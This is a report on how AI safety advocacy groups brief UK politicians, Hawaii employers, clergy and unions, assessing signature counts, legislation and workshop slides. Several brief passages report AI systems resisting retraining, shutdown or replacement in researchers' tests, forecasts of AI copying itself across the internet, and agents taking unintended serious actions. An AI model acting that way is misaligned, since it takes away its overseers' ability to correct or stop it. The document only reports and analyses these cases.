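García Martínez describes a parliamentarian who interrupted halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian pointed out that a person could go home very aware of the problem and still not know what to do. García Martínez now brings up possible actions earlier in the meeting.

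### The ask

ControlAI's adviser starts with a small request, asking the politician to add their name to its four-sentence *Campaign Statement*. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems.

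Politicians have signed a statement containing the word "extinction", although aides and MPs who saw a draft predicted that nobody would. This may be partly because signatories only have to agree that experts have warned of extinction from AI, so a cautious politician can sign without personally expecting it.

The statement doesn't mention a ban either. ControlAI made the case for one later, as politicians learned about the subject. That is a normal way to build support, but it means that the 125 signatures for regulation can't be counted as support for a ban. In September 2026 ControlAI published a letter asking the prime minister to back a ban, and more than 70 MPs and peers signed it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). By May, 93 MPs and peers had signed the milder statement.

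### How many politicians sign

| Date | Meetings so far | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 politicians briefed | One in three of those briefed, or about 25 |
| Early 2026 | 140 first briefings (by February) | More than 110 (by January) |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125, of whom 32 were devolved legislators |

The January total is from *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026), and the rest are from García Martínez and from lgonza and a co-author.

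The share of politicians who sign after a briefing seems to have risen from one in three in May 2025 to about 48.5% a year later. Some of the rise may come from how ControlAI counts. A politician briefed in April 2025 who signed that autumn would count as a non-signer in the first figure and a signer in the second. Both figures leave out politicians who never agreed to a meeting.

Briefings can't account for all 125 signatures. If 48.5% of the 160 meetings produced a signature, that is about 78, and probably fewer because some meetings were follow-ups. At least 47 or so of the signatories must have signed another way, such as by email or before their meeting started. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails.

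Many of the others may have signed because their colleagues had. García Martínez reports that once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, each new signature took less effort, since supporters made introductions and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. This is some of the best evidence for the third step in the argument for going local, that leaders follow one another. But MPs work alongside each other, and mayors in different counties may have much less influence on one another.

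Of these politicians, the devolved legislators are the closest to local ones. They received about 31 of the 140 first briefings (22%), and 32 of them had signed by May. If they signed at the usual rate after a briefing, about half of the 32 must have signed without one. The 32 were roughly one in nine members of the three legislatures, while about one in fourteen MPs had signed. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after that count, so some of the signatories may no longer be in office.

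ControlAI's campaign gained about ten signatories a month between May 2025 and January 2026, roughly twice as many as before, but only about five a month from then until May. ControlAI describes its growth as accelerating, which was true only until January. Sobel, the MP who introduced ControlAI's bill that September, still gave the total as "over 125" when writing about the bill. Growth may have slowed because the most willing politicians had already signed, or because the advisers were spending their time on legislation.

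### What happened in Parliament

ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international agreement against it (Hansard, 2026). ControlAI holds the same positions, but Lord Fairfax first spoke about the subject in the Lords in his twenties, long before ControlAI existed.

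Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the second debate, on 29 January about a moratorium, by thanking ControlAI for its support. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked the group. Four of the five speakers who favoured a moratorium or a ban are on ControlAI's list of signatories, and none of the five peers who doubted or opposed a moratorium are. ControlAI may have changed the four signatories' minds or found people already inclined to agree, and some of them may have signed only after the debate. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied, promised no legislation and defended the existing approach, in which sector regulators deal with most AI at the point of use.

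In March a group of MPs tried to amend a government cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, drafted the amendment, NC12, with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, such as a threat of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that it could also have produced the first legal definition of superintelligence.

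On 3 June, UK Parliament's page for NC12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), still showed no decision. The Commons debated the bill's remaining stages on 16 June. MPs rejected another new clause that day, about reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. There is no sign that they adopted NC12, and an amendment without government support was unlikely to pass. By mid-August peers were proposing their own changes, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

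Sobel went further on 8 September with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that the bill would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, with large fines or prison for violations, and restrict the steps that lead to it. It would also require the government to seek a global ban. The bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or get around human authorities. This avoids having to define intelligence, but a court would have to judge what an unfinished system would be able to do.

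The bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP who isn't a minister make a short speech in favour of a new law. Private members' bills like this one very rarely pass, because they get little of Parliament's time and usually lack the government's support. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had already declined to back the bill, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

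MPs were due to consider the bill again on 13 November. They can't have debated it properly that day, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called a debate on 19 November the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP from rural west Wales, is another of ControlAI's signatories and planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

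The government's position had shifted by the end of that month. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a committee of MPs four principles for AI: human control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification of their safety work, and AI for good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript. The principles are closer to ControlAI's original statement than anything Baroness Lloyd offered in January, but they aren't yet law and don't include a ban.

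Burnham said they had come from conversations with the AI Security Institute, AI companies and other leaders. The institute had just warned in a letter that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it, and reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November had exceeded those of the previous six months. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026. It may have made the subject easier for MPs to raise, but events that year gave Parliament strong reasons to discuss AI anyway.

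### Volunteers

Few volunteer groups could hold 160 meetings. Their advantage is that their members are constituents, and politicians have a reason to meet constituents even if they know nothing about AI.

Sending an email is the easiest way for a constituent to take part. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails through its website, which led to perhaps five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If each email takes three minutes, a signature takes 50 to 100 hours of volunteers' time. By comparison, three full-time advisers work about 7,500 hours in sixteen months, or 60 hours for each of the 125 signatures. The comparison is rough, since an email may also make an MP more willing to accept a briefing later. Still, email campaigns may be less wasteful than they look, as long as thousands of people are willing to take part.

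Several organisations bring volunteers together in person. ControlAI has local groups called Citizens Chapters, and Torchbearer Community trains people to use ControlAI's approach. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, has local groups whose members write to and visit their representatives. It has also shown a film to politicians (*We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*). A screening can reach many people at once, but it doesn't give each of them 45 minutes to ask questions.

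It isn't clear how well volunteers do compared with full-time advisers. lgonza and their co-author plan to study this, which would help show whether ControlAI's results come from its method or from a few unusually good advisers.

A group of constituents also has to choose what to ask for. Suppose six people visit their member of the US House of Representatives and ask for an international treaty against superintelligence and a congressional resolution urging the president to begin negotiating one. The member can't deliver the treaty, because the president negotiates treaties and the Senate approves them, but could co-sponsor the resolution that week. Asking for both lets the group be honest about its goal and still request something the member can do.

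The easiest way to address city politicians is through public comment. Many American councils let any resident speak for two or three minutes at a meeting. In California, a council generally can't discuss or act on a subject that isn't on its agenda, so councillors will probably just thank someone who speaks about superintelligence. Public comment still puts the subject on the record and lets the speaker see which councillors look interested, then ask one of them for a separate meeting.

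### Fitting the ask to the office

| Office | An ask that fits | An ask that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| City councillor | A resolution, or a check of the city's own systems | A local law on frontier AI developers |
| US state legislator | Sponsoring a bill that requires outside audits | Signing a treaty |
| Member of a devolved UK legislature | A public statement aimed at Westminster | A licensing system for AI developers |
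| MP | An amendment, a debate or a question to a minister | A guarantee of government support |
| Member of the US House | Co-sponsoring a resolution in favour of a treaty | Approving the treaty |

As an example, take a councillor in a Californian city that runs its own water utility. State law already prevents the council from making its own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so asking for such rules would waste the meeting. The council can take a position on what Congress should do, and it can check whether its utility is ready for AI-assisted attacks. An advocate could ask for both in about 90 seconds of public comment:

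> Good evening. My name is [name], and I live on [street]. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This summer, AI companies reported that their systems had taken serious actions that nobody intended. This council can't regulate those companies, but I'd like to ask you for two things. First, California has an AI safety law, and Congress is considering whether to override it. Please put a resolution on a future agenda asking our members of Congress to let states keep safety laws stronger than the federal one. Second, please ask the city manager to find out within 90 days how well our water system could withstand an AI-assisted cyberattack, and who would be in charge if one happened. I've left a one-page draft with the clerk, and I'd be glad to meet any of you to discuss it. Thank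 you.

Like ControlAI's pitch, this opens with the signatories, but it gets to the request much sooner because time is so short. "Grown, not built" and the comparison with bridges can wait for the meeting. The resolution calls only for states to keep stronger laws, so a councillor can support it whether or not they also want a federal law. Staff should present the results of the water check in closed session, because a public list of weaknesses would help an attacker.

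For an advocate from a 501(c)(3) charity, asking for the resolution counts as lobbying.

A councillor may well reply that superintelligence isn't the city's business. The advocate can agree that the city has no power over AI developers, then return to the water system, which is the city's responsibility. Praise for a presentation is weak evidence of support, because politicians are polite to almost everyone. García Martínez looks instead for actions that take a politician some effort, such as signing a statement, making an introduction or hosting an event. For a councillor, the equivalent would be putting the resolution on the agenda. If the councillor won't do that, the advocate can still ask for the check on the water system and the name of a colleague who might be interested.

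## How do groups reach business leaders in a region?

An employer can start using AI without a vote or a public hearing. On a June 2026 panel of three hotel and restaurant managers in Hawaii, one resort reported using AI for screening and scheduling in its hiring, and another hotel was testing it for phone calls and reservations, according to the Hawaiʻi Workforce Development Council's *Special Projects Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026). Through choices like these, employers decide whose jobs AI changes first and which AI companies a region depends on. Employers also have politicians' attention, because politicians want jobs and tax revenue, and some employers sit on public boards that advise the governor.

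There is very little evidence on how well AI safety groups do with business leaders. ControlAI left a fairly detailed record of its briefings for British politicians, but its page *For Strategic Partners* mentions "extensive experience" of briefing industry leaders without giving figures. Most of the measures on that page are for governments, such as a ban on developing superintelligence, so it isn't obvious what a local employer such as a hotel owner should do beyond acknowledging the risk in public. No published experiment appears to test whether briefing employers changes what they buy, whom they hire or what they tell politicians.

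### Where groups can meet employers

Workforce boards, the public bodies that plan and oversee job training, have the most direct connection to government. US law gives business a majority on them. For local boards, the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor* requires these business members to be owners, executives or other employers with real authority over policy or hiring. Local business groups nominate them, and the board must elect one of them as its chair.

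The rule for state boards is a little less clear. The U.S. Department of Labor's *State Board Membership Requirements* calls for a business majority on the whole board, but the statute, as quoted in the department's *WIOA Fact Sheet*, requires one only among the members the governor appoints. Hawaii's council has 41 seats. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Council; appointment; tenure* reserves 17 for the private sector and four for the private-sector chairs of the county boards, for a total of 21, a majority by one. But people from nonprofits can fill some of the 17 seats, and at least two currently do, so companies alone may hold slightly less than half of the council.

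Who attends matters more to an advocate. The Hawaiʻi Workforce Development Council's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 May list executives from a bank, a gas company and a hospital group, alongside two state legislators and representatives of the governor and three mayors. That day Kimberly Lehn of Pacific Forum, a policy research institute, spoke for about 24 minutes on worker shortages in the defence industry. A member then proposed that staff draft a letter to the governor and arrange a meeting with the governor's policy team, and everyone present voted in favour.

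Next on the agenda, two people from Imua ʻOnipaʻa, a local nonprofit, described a series of AI events they were organising with the council. They answered a question about disabled workers, and the board moved on without a motion. One meeting isn't enough to establish which subjects persuade a board, and the AI presentation may not have been meant to produce a decision. Still, before presenting, an advocate who wants a letter to the governor would do well to find a board member willing to propose one.

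Members of the public can also testify for up to five minutes on each agenda item, according to the Hawaiʻi Workforce Development Council's *Quarterly Board Meeting Board Packet* (2026). The council takes positions on state bills, but its 2026 positions concerned matters such as training grants and state employees' benefits. A letter about AI and local jobs would fit its role much better than one about how companies test frontier models. The same packet calls employers the "weakest link" in the state's workforce system, so even a board with all these executives has trouble involving other companies.

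Chambers of commerce reach more employers, but their events usually focus on what businesses want. The Chamber of Commerce Hawaii's *Future of Work 2026* invites companies to attend or sponsor events to promote themselves and meet other businesses. An AI safety group could sponsor a session or offer a speaker, then talk to people during the breaks. A chamber will probably be more interested in a talk on AI-assisted fraud than in endorsing a law. Aloha State Daily's *Explore the 'Future of Work' in Hawai‘i at upcoming conference* (2025) describes an event that the chamber organised with the workforce council, so a good contact at one may lead to a contact at the other.

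Professional associations bring together people who do the same job at different companies, such as human resources managers, lawyers or privacy officers. Few members run a company, but they often write their employer's AI policy or check its contracts. SHRM Hawaii, a chapter of the main American association for human resources staff, advertised a meeting on how AI could raise productivity, improve recruitment and change career paths. An advocate at such a meeting would need to connect AI safety to hiring and training fairly quickly.

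### A workforce talk in Hawaii

The most detailed example of a safety group's work in this setting is *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (2026), a slide deck by the AI Safety Awareness Project that is posted on the Hawaii council's website. The project is a nonprofit that runs workshops on AI and its risks.

The slides are undated, and the project may have used them more than once. Their title nearly matches that of a free public workshop on 27 April, advertised in the AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety Week O’ahu Events* (2026), and that of the council's first AI event, which the project led at the State Capitol on 30 April. For the second event, on 25 June, the Hawaiʻi Workforce Development Council's *AI Strategy Deep Dive* (2026) lists a 45-minute opening keynote by video from the project's Andres Ramirez on "AI Safety and the Workforce".

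The June audience probably included few heads of companies. The University of Hawaiʻi (2026), one of the partners, announced a limit of 100 people and encouraged its own staff to attend. Leslee Stockton, a consultant who spoke later that morning, prepared a slide to ask who in the room worked in health, housing, education, law enforcement or social services. University staff and people in these fields train workers and provide public services, which matters to employers, but an event can reach them without reaching employers.

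The rest of the day was about using AI. *Workforce Reskilling to Serve the People of Hawai'i* (Stockton, 2026) recommends finding out where staff lose time, fixing the process, and only then automating it. In the afternoon, participants were to fill in a worksheet naming their organisation's best use for AI, its competitive edge, a first step on governance and a commitment for the next 90 days.

### What the slides cover

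The project's slides start with how AI works, comparing training a neural network to teaching someone to recognise dogs by showing them pictures. A timeline then runs from 36 seconds for a 2022 model to more than 16 hours for Claude Mythos in April 2026. These figures appear to come from METR, a research nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The slide's text doesn't explain this, and an employer could easily think "16 hours" means that the system works for 16 hours at a time.

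The talk covers some benefits of AI, such as detecting tumours and predicting protein structures, and then three groups of problems: existing problems that AI makes worse, new problems, and loss of control. The speaker raises job automation when discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the slides describe as a "human emulator". The speaker asks whether companies would hire an AGI or a person, whether people would form relationships with it, and finally whether anyone should build it.

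The speaker then turns to superintelligence. If AI can design better AI, each generation might improve the next until the systems are smarter than all humans combined. To illustrate this, the speaker asks listeners to imagine starting work at a kindergarten where the children are in charge. Most adults could take control, and the children would have little idea how it had happened. The analogy assumes that the adult wants control, so the speaker next argues that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down.

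Between these parts, the audience makes forecasts. The speaker puts up a question, people guess, and the next slide gives an answer from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users:

| Question | Answer on the slide |
|---|---|
| Will an AI system scam someone before 2030 without explicit instructions to do so? | 99% |
| When will most Americans know someone who has dated an AI? | January 2032 |
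| Will unemployment among recent graduates exceed 20% for three months before 2030? | 30% |
| Will an AI system copy itself across the internet like a virus before 2030? | 80% |
| Will an AI malfunction cause 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032? | 80% |

This is a good exercise for employers because they already plan around uncertain forecasts of sales and wages, and someone who has just guessed 5% will want to know why the answer is 80%. But the slides call Metaculus a prediction market, and it isn't one, since nobody buys or sells anything. They also leave out how many people made each forecast and when.

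### Do the claims hold up?

For the graduate question, Metaculus' *Will the unemployment rate for recent college graduates in the United States* (2025) showed 34% at an earlier date, from only 46 forecasters, so the slide's 30% is a fair report of a small group's opinion. It would be more informative alongside the recent unemployment rate. Metaculus' *What will the unemployment rate among new graduates be in the following* mentions a rise from 3.7% to 5.4% since 2018, so 20% would be nearly four times the recent rate. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* forecasts that the rate will nearly double between 2025 and 2035, to perhaps 10 or 11%. Both forecasts can be reasonable, because the first gives the chance of an extreme outcome and the second gives the rate forecasters expect, but a college planning its courses would probably find the second more useful.

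A more serious problem is a slide that gives a 14.4% average chance of human extinction from AI and credits it to 2,700 researchers. The number comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted, answered that October. Only 655 of them answered the question behind the 14.4%, which asked about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within the next 100 years. People might survive such disempowerment, so the figure is not an estimate of extinction alone.

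The median answer was 5%, so at least half of the 655 respondents gave 5% or less. A few high answers can raise an average far above the median. For example, if five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 14% and 50%, the median is 5% and the average is 14.4%.

The project could have chosen a higher figure from the same survey, which put two other versions of the question to different researchers. Without the 100-year limit, the average was 16.2% and the median 5%. When the question was about people's inability to control AI, the average was 19.4% and the median 10%. A speaker could instead use a figure that does come from about 2,700 researchers. Asked about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, 2,704 of them gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, a median chance of 5% and an average of 9%. That is still very high for a risk this large, and a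 sceptical listener who looked it up would find it accurate.

Some critics distrust all of these figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that researchers were randomly given different versions, and that the median was 5% or 10% for every version. This is a good answer to the worry about wording, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are good at predicting the next century.

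The same survey complicates the talk's treatment of jobs. The slides list AGI forecasts by company heads and well-known experts, most of which fall between 2027 and the 2040s. The surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But other researchers in the survey, who were asked when machines could take over every occupation, gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view. AI has also advanced so much since 2023 that both dates may be far too late. An employer deciding whether to take on apprentices should hear about that uncertainty.

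According to another slide, today's AI systems protect themselves "in real life". But its three examples, in which models resisted retraining, shutdown or replacement, all come from tests that researchers set up. The summer 2026 incidents that the UK's AI minister described to Parliament would now be better examples, though the AI agents weren't necessarily protecting themselves.

A slide near the end includes an invitation to lead workshops "at your branch". This was probably left over from a talk to librarians, since the project's April events included one at a public library. The mistake is small, but the other suggestions, such as taking a course, moving into an AI safety career, or calling senators and a representative, don't suit employers much better. None of them uses the staff, contracts and board seats that employers have and other citizens lack.

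### What companies mean by AI governance

A manager who wants help with "AI governance" is usually not thinking of loss of control. The council's September event on the subject was to cover internal policy, vendors' accountability, control over data and managers' readiness. In many companies, privacy officers, lawyers and compliance staff do this work. They identify what the company uses an AI system for, work out which laws apply, and try to limit the company's financial liability.

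A hotel that wants an AI agent to handle bookings could get good answers to all of its own questions without learning anything about a safety advocate's concerns. The privacy officer asks where the agent stores guests' passport details. The lawyer asks who pays if the agent promises a room at the wrong price, and the finance director asks whether the insurance covers that. The advocate is more worried about whether the underlying model would go beyond its instructions if that helped it complete a task, and whether its developer could reliably stop it.

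Security is probably the best place to start, because it matters to both advocates and business leaders. The managers on the June panel raised it themselves. A hotel that gives an AI agent access to payments and guest records needs to know what the agent can do without approval, and how staff would take bookings if they had to switch it off. An advocate could suggest a drill in which staff switch the agent off for a morning and take bookings without it. The drill would be useful even if the advocate is wrong about superintelligence, and it would give managers some practical experience of what controlling an AI system involves.

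Groups could also talk to business leaders about their contracts, as they can with cities. A company can ask its vendor whether anyone outside the developer has tested the underlying model. If the company is too small a customer to get an answer, it has a business reason to support outside audits like the ones in the Illinois law.

Talking about jobs is a less reliable way to interest business leaders in transformative AI than the title of a workforce talk suggests. The panel's managers were struggling to find cooks, engineers and accountants, so they may see automation as a relief. They also mentioned unions' concerns about job protection and wanted to preserve personal service. But an employer can worry about unemployment in the region and still be glad to need fewer staff.

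A company that writes a sensible policy on passwords and vendors might wrongly conclude that it has dealt with AI risk. Advocates should be clear that these measures protect the company but cannot make a frontier model safe.

### The business case against new rules

Employers have reasonable objections to new AI laws. Existing law already covers many harms. A company that discriminates in hiring is breaking the law whether a manager or a computer program rejects the applicant. New rules also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If every business that uses AI in hiring had to pay $20,000 a year for an assessment, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million, but 2% for a restaurant that takes in $1 million. The restaurant might give up a useful tool that larger competitors can still afford. And because AI changes quickly, a company could spend money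 complying with a rule that makes little sense two years later.

These arguments are strong against broad rules for companies that use AI, but much weaker against the three states' frontier laws, because no ordinary hotel or restaurant is a frontier developer. Developers could pass on their costs, but if an audit cost $5 million a year, a company at the laws' $500 million revenue threshold could cover it by raising prices about 1%. An advocate who wants rules only for developers should say so at the start, because many employers will assume that they will have to do the paperwork.

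Business leaders are harder to persuade to support a ban on superintelligence. They would be giving up future products that might be very valuable to them, because of a risk that most have never had to consider. Some will also hesitate to criticise companies that are their suppliers or customers, especially when technology companies spend heavily on elections. A smaller request would be for local companies that use AI to write to state legislators in support of independent audits of the models they depend on. Legislators are used to hearing from businesses that want fewer rules, so such a letter might get their attention, although nobody has tested this.

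## How do groups reach clergy, unions and neighbourhood organisations?

AI safety groups hope some clergy, union officers and neighbourhood organisers will become trusted messengers on AI. Studies of other subjects suggest this sometimes works. Most attempts in AI safety began in 2025 or 2026, and there is no published evidence yet that any of them changed what a congregation or union branch thinks or does.

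### Why people might believe a pastor over a specialist

Few people can check a claim about neural networks, so they mostly judge the person making it. A congregation may have known its pastor for years and can complain the next Sunday if the pastor gets something wrong, which is harder to do with a visiting specialist who leaves after the talk. Union members expect their officers to protect their jobs, but they can't easily find out what an expert from an AI company or an AI safety group wants. Being trusted doesn't make a pastor knowledgeable about AI, and people who trust their pastor about grief or marriage may not want to hear about AI.

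The group first has to convince the messenger, who then needs to understand the subject well enough to answer a few questions. The messenger also needs material suited to the audience, a specialist to call about harder questions, and something for listeners to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* reports that religious leaders often want to address AI but lack good materials for their setting. The institute is producing such materials, so it has an interest in reporting a shortage.

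A message can change a lot as people pass it on, even when nobody lies. Suppose a specialist tells a pastor that the typical AI researcher sees about a 5% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction, and that researchers disagree widely. The pastor, who has four minutes for the subject in a sermon, leaves out the number and the disagreement and says that scientists fear machines will destroy us. A parishioner then tells a neighbour that the church is against AI.

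Messengers also change messages on purpose, because they have their own opinions. They take a risk that the advocate doesn't, since a pastor who passes on a badly wrong prediction has to face the congregation afterwards.

### Evidence from other subjects

In *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (2018), Victor and colleagues recruited 319 Black men with high blood pressure from 52 barbershops in Los Angeles County. In some shops, chosen at random, barbers encouraged customers to meet a pharmacist who came to the shop and could prescribe drugs. In the others, barbers encouraged healthier habits and a visit to the doctor. After six months, systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) had fallen by 27 points in the shops with a pharmacist and by 9 points in the rest.

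Barbers encouraged their customers in both groups, so this result does not prove that trusted messengers work. The difference was that one group also had a specialist on site who could offer treatment. For AI, this is a reason to send someone knowledgeable along with the pastor and to give listeners something useful to do before they leave.

Sometimes a specialist can deliver the message. *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions* (Chu, Pink and Willer, 2021) showed 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians an endorsement of Covid vaccines by Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health. Some participants also learned that Collins and many other medical experts were religious. They trusted medical experts more and were more willing to get vaccinated, especially if they were very religious. The study didn't measure how many actually got vaccinated. Still,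 a group that wants to reach evangelical churches could start by looking for AI researchers who attend one.

The evidence on climate change is less encouraging. Li and colleagues, in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), surveyed more than 2,700 Americans before and after Pope Francis published an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about the environment. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned about climate change than other liberals, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also considered the pope less credible on the subject. The surveys can't establish that the encyclical caused these differences, but they fit a reasonable worry that people who hear something unwelcome from someone they trust may stop trusting that person.

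### What religious leaders have said about AI

Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Its subjects include unemployment, autonomous weapons, misinformation and interference in human relationships, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026). Leo accepts the technology, but warns that it could concentrate power and wants many people to take part in deciding which values AI should follow. Unlike an earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), the encyclical doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or the risk of extinction, so a priest could preach on it at length without raising loss of control.

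American religious leaders have taken more specific positions, and they don't all agree with AI safety groups. Evangelical leaders who wrote to President Trump in 2025 took a position far short of a ban on superintelligence. According to Fox News, they favoured "accelerating responsibly" over slowing AI down. They cited warnings about lost jobs and human suffering, and thought the US should win the AI race, but not at any cost.

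In November 2025, 43 faith leaders asked Congress not to override state AI laws through the annual defence act. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* lists their concerns as the dignity of work, human intellect, consent and the social compact. Mormon, Jewish and Latino evangelical leaders signed the Word & Wisdom Coalition's letter (2025), as did Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Congress left preemption out of the act, but many others had also opposed it. The letter is a good model for a request because it asked legislators for one thing they could do that month.

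Kim had also signed a multifaith statement on AI ethics at the Vatican that October. It sets out five principles, including accuracy. Kim (2026) wrote about the statement the following summer in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, welcoming AI's "transformational opportunities" and arguing that people of faith must help make AI ethical.

AI companies are also talking to religious leaders. In May, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Anthropic as the most assertive of these companies, at least in public. Religious leaders helped with the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave, and one of the company's founders spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. Critics objected that Anthropic contributes to the risks the Church is warning about. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who joined a roundtable of faith and technology leaders, said that religious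 communities "see priorities differently". Advocates can expect that some clergy will already have heard from an AI company, and will have priorities that neither the company nor the advocate shares.

### What unions want

Unions can bargain with employers over AI as well as pass on a message. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America won contract terms that limit how Hollywood studios use AI, without waiting for a new law. Union officers therefore have a practical reason to learn about AI, though that reason mostly concerns jobs, pay and monitoring at work.

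*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives a fair idea of how far these interests overlap with AI safety. According to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), unions and faith groups joined conservatives and progressives in announcing it in March, and its 34 principles fall under five themes. One principle would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

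The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, responded with a statement through its Tech Institute. The federation supports "the spirit" of the principles and affirms the five themes, including keeping humans in charge. It also asks federal, state and local leaders for eight policies, such as stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful AI in the workplace, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research. None of the eight is about superintelligence or loss of control, so an advocate who tells a union branch that the AFL-CIO wants superintelligence banned is overstating what the federation endorsed.

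Unions and AI safety groups also have a deeper disagreement about what AI can do. The AFL-CIO rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and argues that AI does not replace workers' knowledge and hands-on experience. AI safety speakers often argue that AI will soon do most work better than people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the AI safety movement's new allies, including unions, don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. Both sides can want humans in charge, but a union officer trying to persuade a hospital to keep its staff has little use for a talk on how capable AI is becoming. The alliance is probably most stable on narrow requests, such as a person's right to overrule the software.

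### New networks of messengers

Karen Maria Alston founded Hokmah to build a network of messengers in faith institutions and working-class communities. Alston worked for about twenty years in places such as union halls and neighbourhood associations before moving into AI safety.

In *Introducing Hokmah*, Alston (2026) argues that people who know something is artificial are not necessarily protected from it, contrary to the assumption behind laws that require companies to label AI systems and the content they produce. For example, a widower might know that the friendly voice on the phone is a computer and still take its advice about his savings. Alston calls this difference between disclosure and protection the "comprehension gap".

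Hokmah eventually wants a legal rule, called Community Consent, that would bar AI systems from engaging religious and vulnerable communities on a large scale until there was evidence that people understood the systems, much as a doctor needs a patient's informed consent. The rule would be hard to apply, since a chatbot company doesn't know which of its users go to church, and somebody would have to decide how much understanding is enough. Researchers could test the idea behind it by giving everyone in a group of parishioners a label, teaching a random half how AI systems persuade people, and comparing how many in each half follow bad advice.

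Alston also claims that faith institutions reach more than 65% of Americans through trusted messengers, but gives no source. Even if the figure is right, far fewer would hear a sermon about AI. Hokmah was still preparing to launch when Alston described it, so it had no results yet.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy research nonprofit, has a similar project for pastors, imams and religious educators. It works with a group called AI and Faith and has support from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence. IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* names evangelical churches in Southern California as the first pilot. IST's *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*, published after the encyclical, still listed trials of its curricula as work for the next few months.

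Humans in Control (HIC) trains volunteers instead of established leaders. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over in August. HIC uses a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. Staff still deal mainly with the leaders as the teams grow. The teams give community presentations that connect child safety, job loss and surveillance to catastrophic risks. HIC planned a national day of these presentations for 14 November and is concentrating on states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries.

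*Announcing Humans in Control* acknowledges two ways this might fail. People may care about present harms without wanting to organise around loss of control, and volunteers may campaign for policies that do nothing to reduce that risk. HIC tries to prevent this with training, community agreements and clear core messages. That seems sensible, but a volunteer who sticks closely to a script may lose some of the advantage of being a neighbour. HIC thinks it is too early to tell whether volunteers will stay and build teams that can run without close staff direction, which is a much better test than attendance at talks.

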